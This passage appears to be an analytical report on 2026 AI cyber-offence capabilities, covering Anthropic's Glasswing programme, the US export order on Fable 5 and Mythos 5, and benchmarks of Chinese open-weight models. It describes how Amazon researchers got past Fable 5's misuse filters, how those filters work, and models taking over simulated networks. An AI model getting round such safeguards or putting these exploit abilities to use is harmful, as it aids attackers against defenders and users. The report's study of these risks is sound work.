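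Even 200 members is very few compared with the hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals that Anthropic thought would eventually need such tools. But each new member adds another way for the model to leak, and Just Security reported that at least one group had already gained unauthorised access through one of Anthropic's vendors. A hospital outside the programme could benefit by installing updates to software that members had repaired, but it could not use Mythos Preview to check its own systems.

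### Forecasts of the lag

When Anthropic announced the model, it estimated that another company would release one with similar security skills in 6 to 18 months, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). That meant October 2026 at the earliest. In May its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a finance industry audience that Chinese models were 6 to 12 months behind Anthropic's, and that this was roughly the time left to fix software flaws. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Firms Have 6 Months to Patch Software Vulnerabilities* reports that Amodei thought the world could end up more secure if companies used the time well. In June Anthropic gave the same range for "many other AI companies" and warned that they could release such models without safeguards.

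These forecasts concern different events. One American competitor catching up is a smaller change than many companies doing so, or than a release for download. Outsiders who forecast American and Chinese progress separately were more accurate. Soon after the launch, Hyperdimensional's *New Sages Unrivalled* predicted that two or three American companies would have the ability within about six weeks and that China would follow later, perhaps not much later. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank IAPS, cited an estimate that Chinese models were seven months behind American ones, which implied that China would have the ability in November.

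Amodei's range proved too long for at least some of Mythos Preview's capabilities, though it was a reasonable estimate given the usual lag. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 a little over four months after Mythos Preview.

### More flaws than fixes

By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical, according to the programme's first progress report, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

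Anthropic separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. By 22 May, it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, who had repaired only 75. A low number was to be expected six weeks into the project, because maintainers usually get 90 days before anyone publishes the details of a flaw.

By November it was harder to explain. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security researcher Patrick Garrity compared 37,966 findings with only 217 marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) repeated the count. That is a fix rate of about 0.6%, but it understates what maintainers did. Anthropic (2026) also publishes a dashboard, on which it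 counts every reported flaw that maintainers have since repaired, whether or not they answered the report. The two counts have moved very differently:

| | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Marked fixed in the ledger | 202 | 217 |
| Repaired, according to the dashboard | 421 | 629 |

VulnCheck's most damaging claim was that Anthropic had recorded only 15 more fixes in two months. The dashboard's count rose by 208 over the same period, so the apparent standstill depends largely on which list one reads. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, adds that the public figures leave out any flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fixed in their own products, and notes that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws.

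Most of the 37,966 findings are candidates that no person has checked, and Anthropic had reported only 5,087 to maintainers. Maintainers had repaired about 12% of those reported, which is the fairest comparison but still a low rate. At the autumn's pace of about 26 repairs a week, maintainers would need more than three years to get through the remaining 4,458 reports, although many were only weeks old and some will prove to be false alarms.

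Flaws were found faster than they were fixed because the model sped up only the finding. Before Anthropic sends a checked report, someone has to reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is, check whether a fix already exists and write it up. The maintainer then has to understand the report, design a fix that breaks nothing else, and release it. In May this took two weeks on average for a serious flaw, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies that own their code and pay people to maintain it moved faster. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning tool that used the publicly available Opus 4.7 rather than a restricted model, fixed over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks.

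In October, Anthropic tried to ease the shortage of reviewers by letting open-source projects request a scan and check the findings themselves. It had already sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them in bulk. Both approaches shifted the work of checking to maintainers without removing it. Of 34 such reports that curl published, its maintainers found no security flaw in 19, confirmed six as low in severity and had nine still to assess. Delay also makes the findings less useful. Findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November, which suggests other people were finding many of the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited.

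A security update also shows attackers where the flaw was. Axios reported in June that Mythos Preview could build exploits for newly repaired flaws within hours. Given 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, it used 18 to crash the system and built 8 distinct exploits, the slowest in about 5.7 hours. It also built 8 working exploits from 18 Firefox security updates. Companies often take longer than that to install an update, because they test it first and many updates require downtime. The head start helps them only if it lasts until they have installed the update.

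VulnCheck thinks the danger was exaggerated, since attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it could credit to Anthropic. But the number exploited would also be low if maintainers had repaired flaws before attackers learned of them, so it doesn't show whether the maintainers' head start worked or was unnecessary.

### GPT-5.5, three weeks later

OpenAI was the first to catch up. GPT-5.5 was on general sale by 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, and Willison (2026) noted that day that AISI had found it comparable to Mythos Preview. In AISI's first comparison, GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 3, but GPT-5.5 did better on a range of shorter tasks.

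AISI later recorded 3 successes in 10 runs for GPT-5.5 and 6 in 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which by itself is weak evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead. Two equally good models with nine successes between them in twenty runs would differ by at least that much more than a third of the time. Cooling Tower, which only Mythos Preview completed, and the exploit benchmarks are better evidence of a lead. Epoch AI put GPT-5.5 about three months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval of one to five months. So OpenAI had closed much of the gap, but not all of it, in about three weeks.

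It probably did so without copying anything. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI regarded such skills as increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, and Anthropic explains its own model the same way. Any company that keeps improving its programming models can therefore expect to reach this level, whether or not it wants to build an attack tool. Keeping Mythos Preview's weights and outputs from competitors may slow those that would learn from them, but not the others.

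OpenAI did keep some restrictions. It put strict safeguards on the public GPT-5.5 and, in May, offered the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber only to vetted defenders, as Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported. Anthropic took much the same approach in June with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

It is misleading to name foreign releases as the cause of the restriction's erosion. OpenAI ended Glasswing members' sole use of this level of ability after about three weeks. Anthropic did not intend the restriction to be permanent, and said in May that it looked forward to selling models of this class to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards. Foreign developers can be blamed only for the later loss of control over who could use the ability.

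Restraint among US developers was uneven. On 22 May, three weeks after GPT-5.5 went on general sale, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had developed safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models as capable as Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5's release led to no catastrophe. OpenAI's safeguards may have been better than Anthropic thought, the model may have been somewhat weaker than Mythos Preview, or attackers may have been slow to use it. But if Anthropic was right, attackers who could get past OpenAI's filters had access to a model nearly as capable as Mythos Preview months before any Chinese developer released a comparable one.

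## The US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the release of GLM-5.2

Companies chose all the restrictions described so far, but on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep its two newest models from foreign nationals. The order lasted 18 days. In its first week, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which anyone in the world could download.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives Mythos 5 an average of 10.75 of the 16 capabilities on ExploitBench, against 9.9 for Mythos Preview and 5.56 for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 was previously the most capable model Anthropic had sold to the public. Mythos 5 was therefore slightly better than Mythos Preview at building exploits. It also cost less than half as much.

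Fable 5 had filters to keep this ability from the public. A small detector screened every conversation using the numbers the model computed as it processed text, and passed suspicious conversations to a separate language model that could block them. When a conversation was blocked, Opus 4.8 answered in Fable 5's place. When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on ExploitBench without trying to evade the filters, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after 27 turns on average, so customers doing security work were getting roughly the abilities of Opus 4.8.

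Anthropic set the filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, so someone who found a small gap would most likely reach only those harmless tasks. The company was more worried about a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a whole class of dangerous tasks. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for one in a bug bounty and found none. But Anthropic acknowledged at launch that AISI had made progress towards one in a short first test.

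### Amazon's finding and the order of 12 June

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way past Fable 5's filters. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), written on the day of the order, had described the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It called the flaws minor and already known, and did not mention the exploit.

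Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic needed a licence before it could export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on a copy of the letter. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not reliably check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everybody, including the Americans whom the order did not cover.

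The two sides disagree about how serious the bypass was. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, recounts the government's case as described by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said that a trusted partner had shown the filters could fail, that the administration asked Anthropic to repair them or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. He also said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic replied that the bypass exposed nothing special. The company later tried the exploit on eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reports that all of them could write the same code.

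That is good evidence that the examples in Amazon's report were harmless, but weaker evidence about the bypass itself, because strong and weak models can both solve easy problems. The important question was whether the bypass would have let a user find or exploit flaws that only a model like Mythos 5 could handle. Anthropic says it would not, and the government has said little in reply. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reported that when members asked who had done such an evaluation, Kessler pointed to CAISI. Yet by Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new filters and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

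### What the order covered, and on what authority

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce tell one company that it needs an export licence without first publishing a rule. Commerce had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two powers Lutnick cited. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

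The order applied far beyond those countries. The regulations broadly define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, or any organisation incorporated abroad. Releasing controlled technology to such a person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The order therefore covered both a bank in London and an engineer on a temporary visa at Anthropic's offices. Mayer Brown thinks the worry about foreign intelligence services had a factual basis, but knows of no precedent for using it to justify a worldwide licence requirement.

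It is also doubtful that using Fable 5 counts as an export, because the user sends a request and gets an answer while the weights stay on the company's servers. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce treated remote use of software as outside export controls. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that Commerce did not already have that power.

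Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers that the government might answer that competitors could use distillation, so access could be a slow way of handing over the technology. But the regulations don't treat giving someone a compiled program as a deemed export, even though a determined engineer can reverse-engineer it into something like the original code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation is a weak reason to treat access to a model as a controlled release.

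Rozenshtein suggests a better argument, that some of a model's answers might qualify as technology, which the regulations define as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Answers that help someone carry out a cyberattack are one example. This argument would support controlling those answers. It would support a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not stop the model from giving them, so the legal dispute also depends on how well the filters worked. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later.

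### The partial return, and the request to OpenAI

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and on 26 June Lutnick relaxed the order. His new letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), allowed organisations on an attached list to use Mythos 5 again without a licence. It also allowed their foreign employees and Anthropic's to use it. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place.

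The version without cybersecurity filters came back before the version with them. This sequence makes sense because the dispute was over whether the public could defeat the filters, and the listed organisations had permission to use the filtered capabilities anyway. The exemption also shows that Commerce could have written a narrower order. With a list of approved users on 12 June, most of the defenders the government wanted to supply would have kept access.

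OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on the same day and limited it to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the government had asked for this. Sol, the largest version, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while writing about a third as much text. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed the release with Lutnick two days earlier, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), and told staff that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement. OpenAI publicly objected that such a process keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and others.

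OpenAI agreed without being ordered to. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary process in which developers can show the government a model up to 30 days before release. But Commerce had shut down the best product of OpenAI's main rival two weeks earlier, so OpenAI was not in a strong position to refuse. Kessler openly linked the shutdown to the voluntary process in July, telling the committee that companies now know Commerce has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary route.

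Lutnick withdrew the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also interrupted ordinary programming work more often. Anthropic promised to expand the government's early access to major new models and their safeguards, and to notify it quickly of serious jailbreaks. It was still negotiating over access to Mythos 5 for its other partners in the US and abroad.

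### Why GLM-5.2 was not a response

Z.ai offered GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its coding service on 13 June and put the weights online on 16 June (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). The licence allows almost any use. The model has 753 billion parameters and takes up 1.51 terabytes, so anyone running it needs to own or rent a powerful server.

Some coverage presented the release as a move in a contest with Washington. DataNorth's *Zhipu AI releases GLM-5.2* describes a "competitive backdrop" and says the model arrived about 48 hours after the order, which fits neither date. Anthropic received Lutnick's letter in the early morning of 13 June, Beijing time, so subscribers got GLM-5.2 within about a day. Z.ai could not have built it in response to the order or to Fable 5, because nobody can train a model of this size in a day and Fable 5 was only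 four days old.

The order could at most have affected GLM-5.2's release date. According to i-SCOOP, Z.ai published no benchmark results on the first day and said the weights would follow later, which is as consistent with an ordinary staged launch as with haste. Customers had been using the previous version, GLM-5.1, since March, so a successor was due in any case.

### Did it match Mythos?

Headlines that GLM-5.2 had "matched Mythos" were wrong about security work. Much of the early praise was for its programming, and compared it with Opus 4.8. Z.ai published no cybersecurity scores at the time, as CAISI noted. CAISI ran its own tests on several US models as well, with their outer safeguards switched off:

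| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, building exploits | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF Archive Diamond, hacking puzzles | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| PortBench, rewriting programs in another language | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| OTIS AIME 2025, school competition mathematics | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100.0% | 99.5% |

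The science and mathematics tests have become too easy to separate these models, so GLM-5.2, like the other models, scores within a few points of Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scores well under half of what Mythos Preview does, and a model could score 21.4% on that test without building any part of an exploit. On PortBench, a private programming test that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 trails Opus 4.8 by 19 points.

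CAISI's overall finding, that GLM-5.2 was level with Opus 4.6 in security work, also puts it far behind Mythos Preview.

The security company Semgrep ran a much narrower test, which covered one class of access-control flaw. In these flaws, a program fails to check whether a user is allowed to do what they are asking, such as opening another customer's record. A model can find one by reading the code and noticing the missing check. Such flaws can be serious and finding them is useful, but it requires none of the memory manipulation that made Mythos Preview's exploits remarkable. A good score on this test is therefore not evidence that a model matches Mythos.

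Another Chinese company, 360 Security, has made claims for a security tool called Tulongfeng. No outside tests of it exist, so nobody can compare it reliably with GLM-5.2 or the US models.

### A lag of four to seven months

AISI's tests support CAISI's finding and add detail about where GLM-5.2 falls short. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. The tasks ranged from ones a data analyst could attempt to ones for specialists with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 kept pace at every level of difficulty, although only eight tasks were at the highest.

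It did less well on The Last Ones, where it lagged by almost seven months. It reached the seventh of the 32 steps with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, and kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. AISI could not tell whether it lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of its plan during a long task. This matters because an attacker with some expertise could help a model past a single hard step, but would have to supervise one that kept losing track. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the real lag may be slightly shorter.

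Open models released in the first nine months of 2025 had lagged by six to ten months, so the gap appears to have narrowed. The evidence is fairly thin, because the two ranges overlap and the newer one comes from only two models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's lag on The Last Ones was also more than seven months, because the older model that beat it, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, was not among the best at security even when it was new.

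The open models were much cheaper to run, at their developers' advertised prices:

| | Open model | Closed model of similar ability |
|---|---|---|
| One short task | GLM-5.2: $6.12 | Opus 4.6: $15.17 |
| One short task | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $0.28 | Opus 4.5: $12.50 |
| One full-length attempt at The Last Ones | GLM-5.2: $46 | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: $85 |
| One full-length attempt at The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $1.19 | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: $85 |

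The short-task figures cover only tasks that both models in the pair solved every time. On harder tasks the cheaper model may fail more often, which would reduce the saving. Still, someone with a fixed budget could make almost twice as many attempts on a network using GLM-5.2 as using Opus 4.6, and about 70 times as many using DeepSeek's model. Extra attempts help an attacker who can fail without being detected, such as one searching for a flaw in code on a private machine. They help much less against a live network, where each failure may alert the defenders.

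### What the order protected, and whom it hurt

The gap between GLM-5.2 and Mythos 5 supports the government's case. No downloadable model in June came near Mythos 5 at building exploits, so people who could not use Mythos 5 had no equivalent. If Amazon's bypass could have opened that ability to anyone with a Fable 5 subscription, 18 days without the model was a small loss in exchange for a better filter. The developer of a hosted model can also switch it off, which is most useful before attackers learn of a bypass.

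If the bypass exposed only what Opus 4.8 could already do, the order protected almost nothing. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stayed on sale worldwide throughout June, and both were better than GLM-5.2 at security work. An attacker seeking that level of ability could try to trick a monitored US model or use a somewhat weaker, unmonitored Chinese one. The public evidence makes it more likely that the bypass exposed nothing beyond Opus 4.8's abilities, because much weaker models could reproduce the only examples anyone has described, but most of that evidence comes from Anthropic.

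More than 80 security executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Defenders had been among the first to lose access. US government agencies lost it too, and Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos* reported that they were among those who regained access on 26 June. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said Chinese military hackers were probably laughing at Americans for cutting each other off. A security researcher in the same article worried that defenders without the best US models would be less able to anticipate what attackers could soon do with Chinese ones.

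The order harmed defenders, but probably only slightly. Anthropic said that its other models were unaffected, and if that included Mythos Preview, Glasswing members still had a tool almost as good as Mythos 5. OpenAI made GPT-5.5-Cyber more permissive during the same weeks, and Axios reported that it beat Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. Open-source maintainers were already far behind on repairs, so two weeks with fewer new reports would have done them little harm. Companies that were using Mythos 5 to check and repair their own products had more to lose.

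Fable 5's ordinary customers abroad had more reason to switch to a Chinese model. Most of them wanted it for programming and other everyday work, and had just learned that the US government could cut off their access in an evening. GLM-5.2 was weaker at programming by CAISI's measure, but no government could withdraw a copy that a customer had already downloaded. The Commerce Department could not restrict Z.ai in the same way, because export controls govern what leaves the United States and Z.ai had published the model's weights from China.

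On 18 June, two days after the weights appeared, four members of the House wrote to Lutnick to ask whether other public models, "including open weight models", had the ability that worried the government, and whether Commerce had tested all models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They wanted an answer by 26 June. CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, eight days after Lutnick withdrew the order.

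## Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3: the downloadable models of summer 2026

The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, eight days after CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2, and planned to release the model's weights by 27 July. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Both models come close to Fable 5 at programming and office work. Kimi K3 is far behind Mythos Preview at building exploits, the ability that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 nearly matches Mythos Preview on one important exploit-building test and trails it on another.

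### Close to Fable 5 at ordinary work

Z.ai's page *GLM-5.3* compares eight models. On the seven general tests for which all eight have a score, Kimi K3 beats Fable 5 four times. Moonshot competes with Z.ai, so Z.ai had no obvious reason to flatter Kimi K3. These are some of the scores:

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Fable 5 / Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1, command-line work | 88.3 | 88.2 | 88.0 |
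| DeepSWE, software engineering | 67.5 | 66.9 | 69.7 |
| Toolathlon Verified, tasks using many programs | 76.5 | 73.0 | 74.7 |
| HLE with tools, expert-level questions | 59.8 | 62.5 | 63.9 |
| CyberGym, confirming known flaws | 80.0 | 84.5 | 83.8 |
| ExploitBench, building exploits | 32.2 | 54.4 | 78.0 |
| ExploitGym, exploits built in 2 hours / 6 hours | 36 / 70 | 105 / 130 | 181 / 247 |

Z.ai labels the last column "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)", meaning the public version, in which Opus 4.8 answers any request the filters block. That label is almost certainly wrong for the two exploit tests. When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on ExploitBench, the filters flagged nearly every attempt, and Opus 4.8 scores only 40.0 on Z.ai's page. The score of 78.0 must come from the model without its filters, and the journalists Baptista and Chen reported it as the score of Mythos 5.

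The three models score similarly in the first five rows. Even on CyberGym, a security test, Kimi K3 is within four points of Anthropic's model, but on ExploitBench it scores less than half as much.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together and published their results on 23 July, a week after the model's release. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, but a model can score 31% without building any part of an exploit. Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution with any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models did so with 20 on average.

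On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best US models averaged 28.5. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February, had averaged 16 steps, so Kimi K3 was about five months behind on this measure.

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Four publicly released models had done so before, all of them closed, and the best two succeeded in six and seven attempts out of ten. With only ten attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate could be under 1% or above 40%. The success still shows that a model meant for download could take over a small, undefended network from start to finish without help, which GLM-5.2 had not managed a month earlier.

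### Could the testers have underrated Kimi K3?

A tester who doesn't know a model well can easily underrate it. A language model needs software to carry out an attack. The software passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the results and trims the record when it grows too long. Testers have spent years adjusting such software to American models. On ExploitBench, one model went from no complete exploits to two when it ran in its developer's own software.

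There are also specific reasons to be cautious about the Kimi K3 result. AISI and CAISI could not run their full set of tests because of how the model was hosted, so they estimated its overall security ability from ExploitBench alone, with a wider margin of error than usual. They also had only a week for testing. AISI had already acknowledged that it made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models it tested earlier in the summer.

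The best evidence that a poor setup did not hold Kimi K3 back comes from a second exploit test, ExploitGym. Z.ai ran it on Kimi K3, which built 70 exploits in six hours, compared with the 247 that Z.ai's page lists for Mythos 5. If poor setups explained both results, two teams would have had to choose them for two different tests. This isn't conclusive, because Z.ai ran the model in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and AISI and CAISI are not known to have used Moonshot's own software either. The gap on ExploitBench is also very large. Better software took the other model from none of the 41 flaws to two, and Kimi K3 would have needed to go from none to about twenty. Kimi K3 can quite possibly build an occasional exploit with the right tools, but it is very unlikely that it was close to the best US models.

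The comparison also puts Kimi K3 at a disadvantage because UK AISI and CAISI tested the US models with their outer safeguards switched off. An attacker without vetted access would have had to get past those safeguards first, whereas Kimi K3 attempted everything the testers asked.

### A two-week delay

Axios reported that when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, the company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* adds that Z.ai initially limited the most sensitive security functions to selected partners and verified users, under a "trusted access" programme. Anthropic and OpenAI used the same kind of restriction and gave much the same reason.

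But Z.ai planned from the start to give up this control. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary guardrails with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable security models. Publishing the weights ends any such control over the functions they contain.

Z.ai could in principle have released a version with weaker hacking skills, but it evidently did not. The security firm Irregular tested the official release, and Help Net Security reports that the model got the strongest results Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

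The two-week delay also left very little time for repairs, since maintainers in May took about that long on average to fix one serious flaw. Z.ai's partners could have used the time to check their most important systems, but they could hardly have got many flaws fixed and the updates installed. Z.ai had started some defensive work earlier. According to Xataka's *Z.ai entrenó GLM-5.3 para programar mejor*, the company had been working with Chinese security teams on real code since GLM-5.2, and says they identified 2,436 flaws in 269 projects after experts reviewed the findings and removed duplicates.

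GLM-5.3-Flash is smaller than GLM-5.3, with 320 billion parameters instead of 753 billion. Users of OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, had been trying it under the name Ox Alpha before Z.ai confirmed what it was. Z.ai released its weights under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell the model with almost no conditions and doesn't reserve any ability for vetted users.

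### What Z.ai claimed

Some coverage of the launch led with the CyberGym results, in which GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. The gap is about ten of the 1,507 tasks, and Z.ai ran the test only once. Two equally good models would often differ by more than that. Even an exact tie would be weak evidence that the two models are equally skilled at building exploits.

Z.ai acknowledged that GLM-5.3 was well behind on the harder tests. It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, 23.6 points below Mythos 5. That was still more than double GLM-5.2's 24.4%, a remarkable gain for two months' work on the same base model. The company wrote that this ability had developed faster than it expected, though it had deliberately trained the model to find flaws.

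GLM-5.3 trailed Mythos 5 by a similar margin on ExploitGym, and the gap widened with more time. GLM-5.3 built 105 exploits in two hours and 130 in six, an increase of 24%, while Mythos 5 built 181 and 247, an increase of 36%.

Part of GLM-5.3's lead over Kimi K3 on ExploitGym comes from speed. Z.ai adjusted the time limits to each model's usual output speed, which is 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. Not counting time spent running programs, GLM-5.3 can write about 828,000 tokens in two hours. Kimi K3 can write only 288,000 in that time and needs six hours to write 864,000. Given roughly the same amount of text, GLM-5.3 built 105 exploits in two hours and Kimi K3 built 70 in six. GLM-5.3 is still clearly better, but by a factor of 1.5 rather than the factor of almost three that the two-hour results suggest.

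### CAISI's assessment

In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for security work so far. IlSoftware.it's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that CAISI used four benchmarks and put the model about four months behind the leading US models overall. GLM-5.3 solved 40.4% of the tasks on SEC-Bench Pro, 9.4% on ExploitGym and 7.7% on a test based on OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that looks for flaws in open-source software.

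The ExploitGym figure is lower than Z.ai's own, which was 105 exploits in two hours on 869 tasks, or 12.1%. The two tests may have used different time limits and software. *ExploitGym*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports working exploits on 157 of 898 tasks for Mythos Preview (17.5%) and 120 for GPT-5.5 (13.4%). GLM-5.3 therefore scored below Mythos Preview in both tests, and at best slightly below GPT-5.5, which had been on general sale since April.

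### Anthropic's assessment

Anthropic published its own assessment twelve days after CAISI. It gave GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview 410 attempts each on ExploitBench, ten per flaw. GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit 50 times and Mythos Preview 56 times, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. An attacker would need about eight attempts per exploit with GLM-5.3 and about seven with Mythos Preview. If the attempts were independent, two equally good models would differ by six or more successes over half the time, so the two are practically level on this measure.

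Anthropic also used a private benchmark in which the model has to take complete control of what a program does next. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4 of 100 randomly chosen tasks and Mythos Preview on 6, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had succeeded on none. The difference between four and six successes is far too small to rank the two models, but even four successes separate GLM-5.3 from GLM-5.2.

The remaining evidence comes from sessions in which researchers worked with GLM-5.3. In one, the model found several previously unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an attack that could read any file on a computer whose user visited a malicious web page. The researchers also found exploitable flaws in wireless and graphics drivers and in the software of network-connected devices. Nobody had told the model where the flaws were, so the sessions involved finding flaws as well as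 exploiting them, which ExploitBench doesn't cover. They don't show what the model could have done alone or with a beginner.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about a recently disclosed flaw in Chrome, along with another known flaw, and the model combined the two into a working exploit. Kumari reports that this took eight hours of the model's time and 20 minutes of a person's, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. That figure covers one success and leaves out the researchers' expertise, and an attacker whose first attempts failed would pay more. Because both flaws were already known, such an exploit would work only against people who had not installed the updates. Even so, the cost is low enough that money would not stop anyone from trying.

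Anthropic found GLM-5.3's safeguards weak and removable. It also acknowledged that the model's abilities can help people trying to secure their systems, as Fasano and colleagues write.

### How far to trust Anthropic

Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's much cheaper ones, so evidence that downloadable models are dangerous could help it win customers and strengthen its case for restricting those models. Anthropic also chose to compare GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, a model from April. The two came out nearly equal, which led to headlines such as *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026). GLM-5.3 would have looked clearly weaker beside Mythos 5, which Anthropic had been supplying to its partners since June.

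Still, the main result is believable. ExploitBench is public, so others can repeat the test, and Z.ai's own score for GLM-5.3 is close to the one CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. Anthropic also had little commercial reason to exaggerate how well a free download could do the work of a model it had presented as exceptional. The private benchmark and the sessions with researchers deserve less weight because nobody outside the company can check them.

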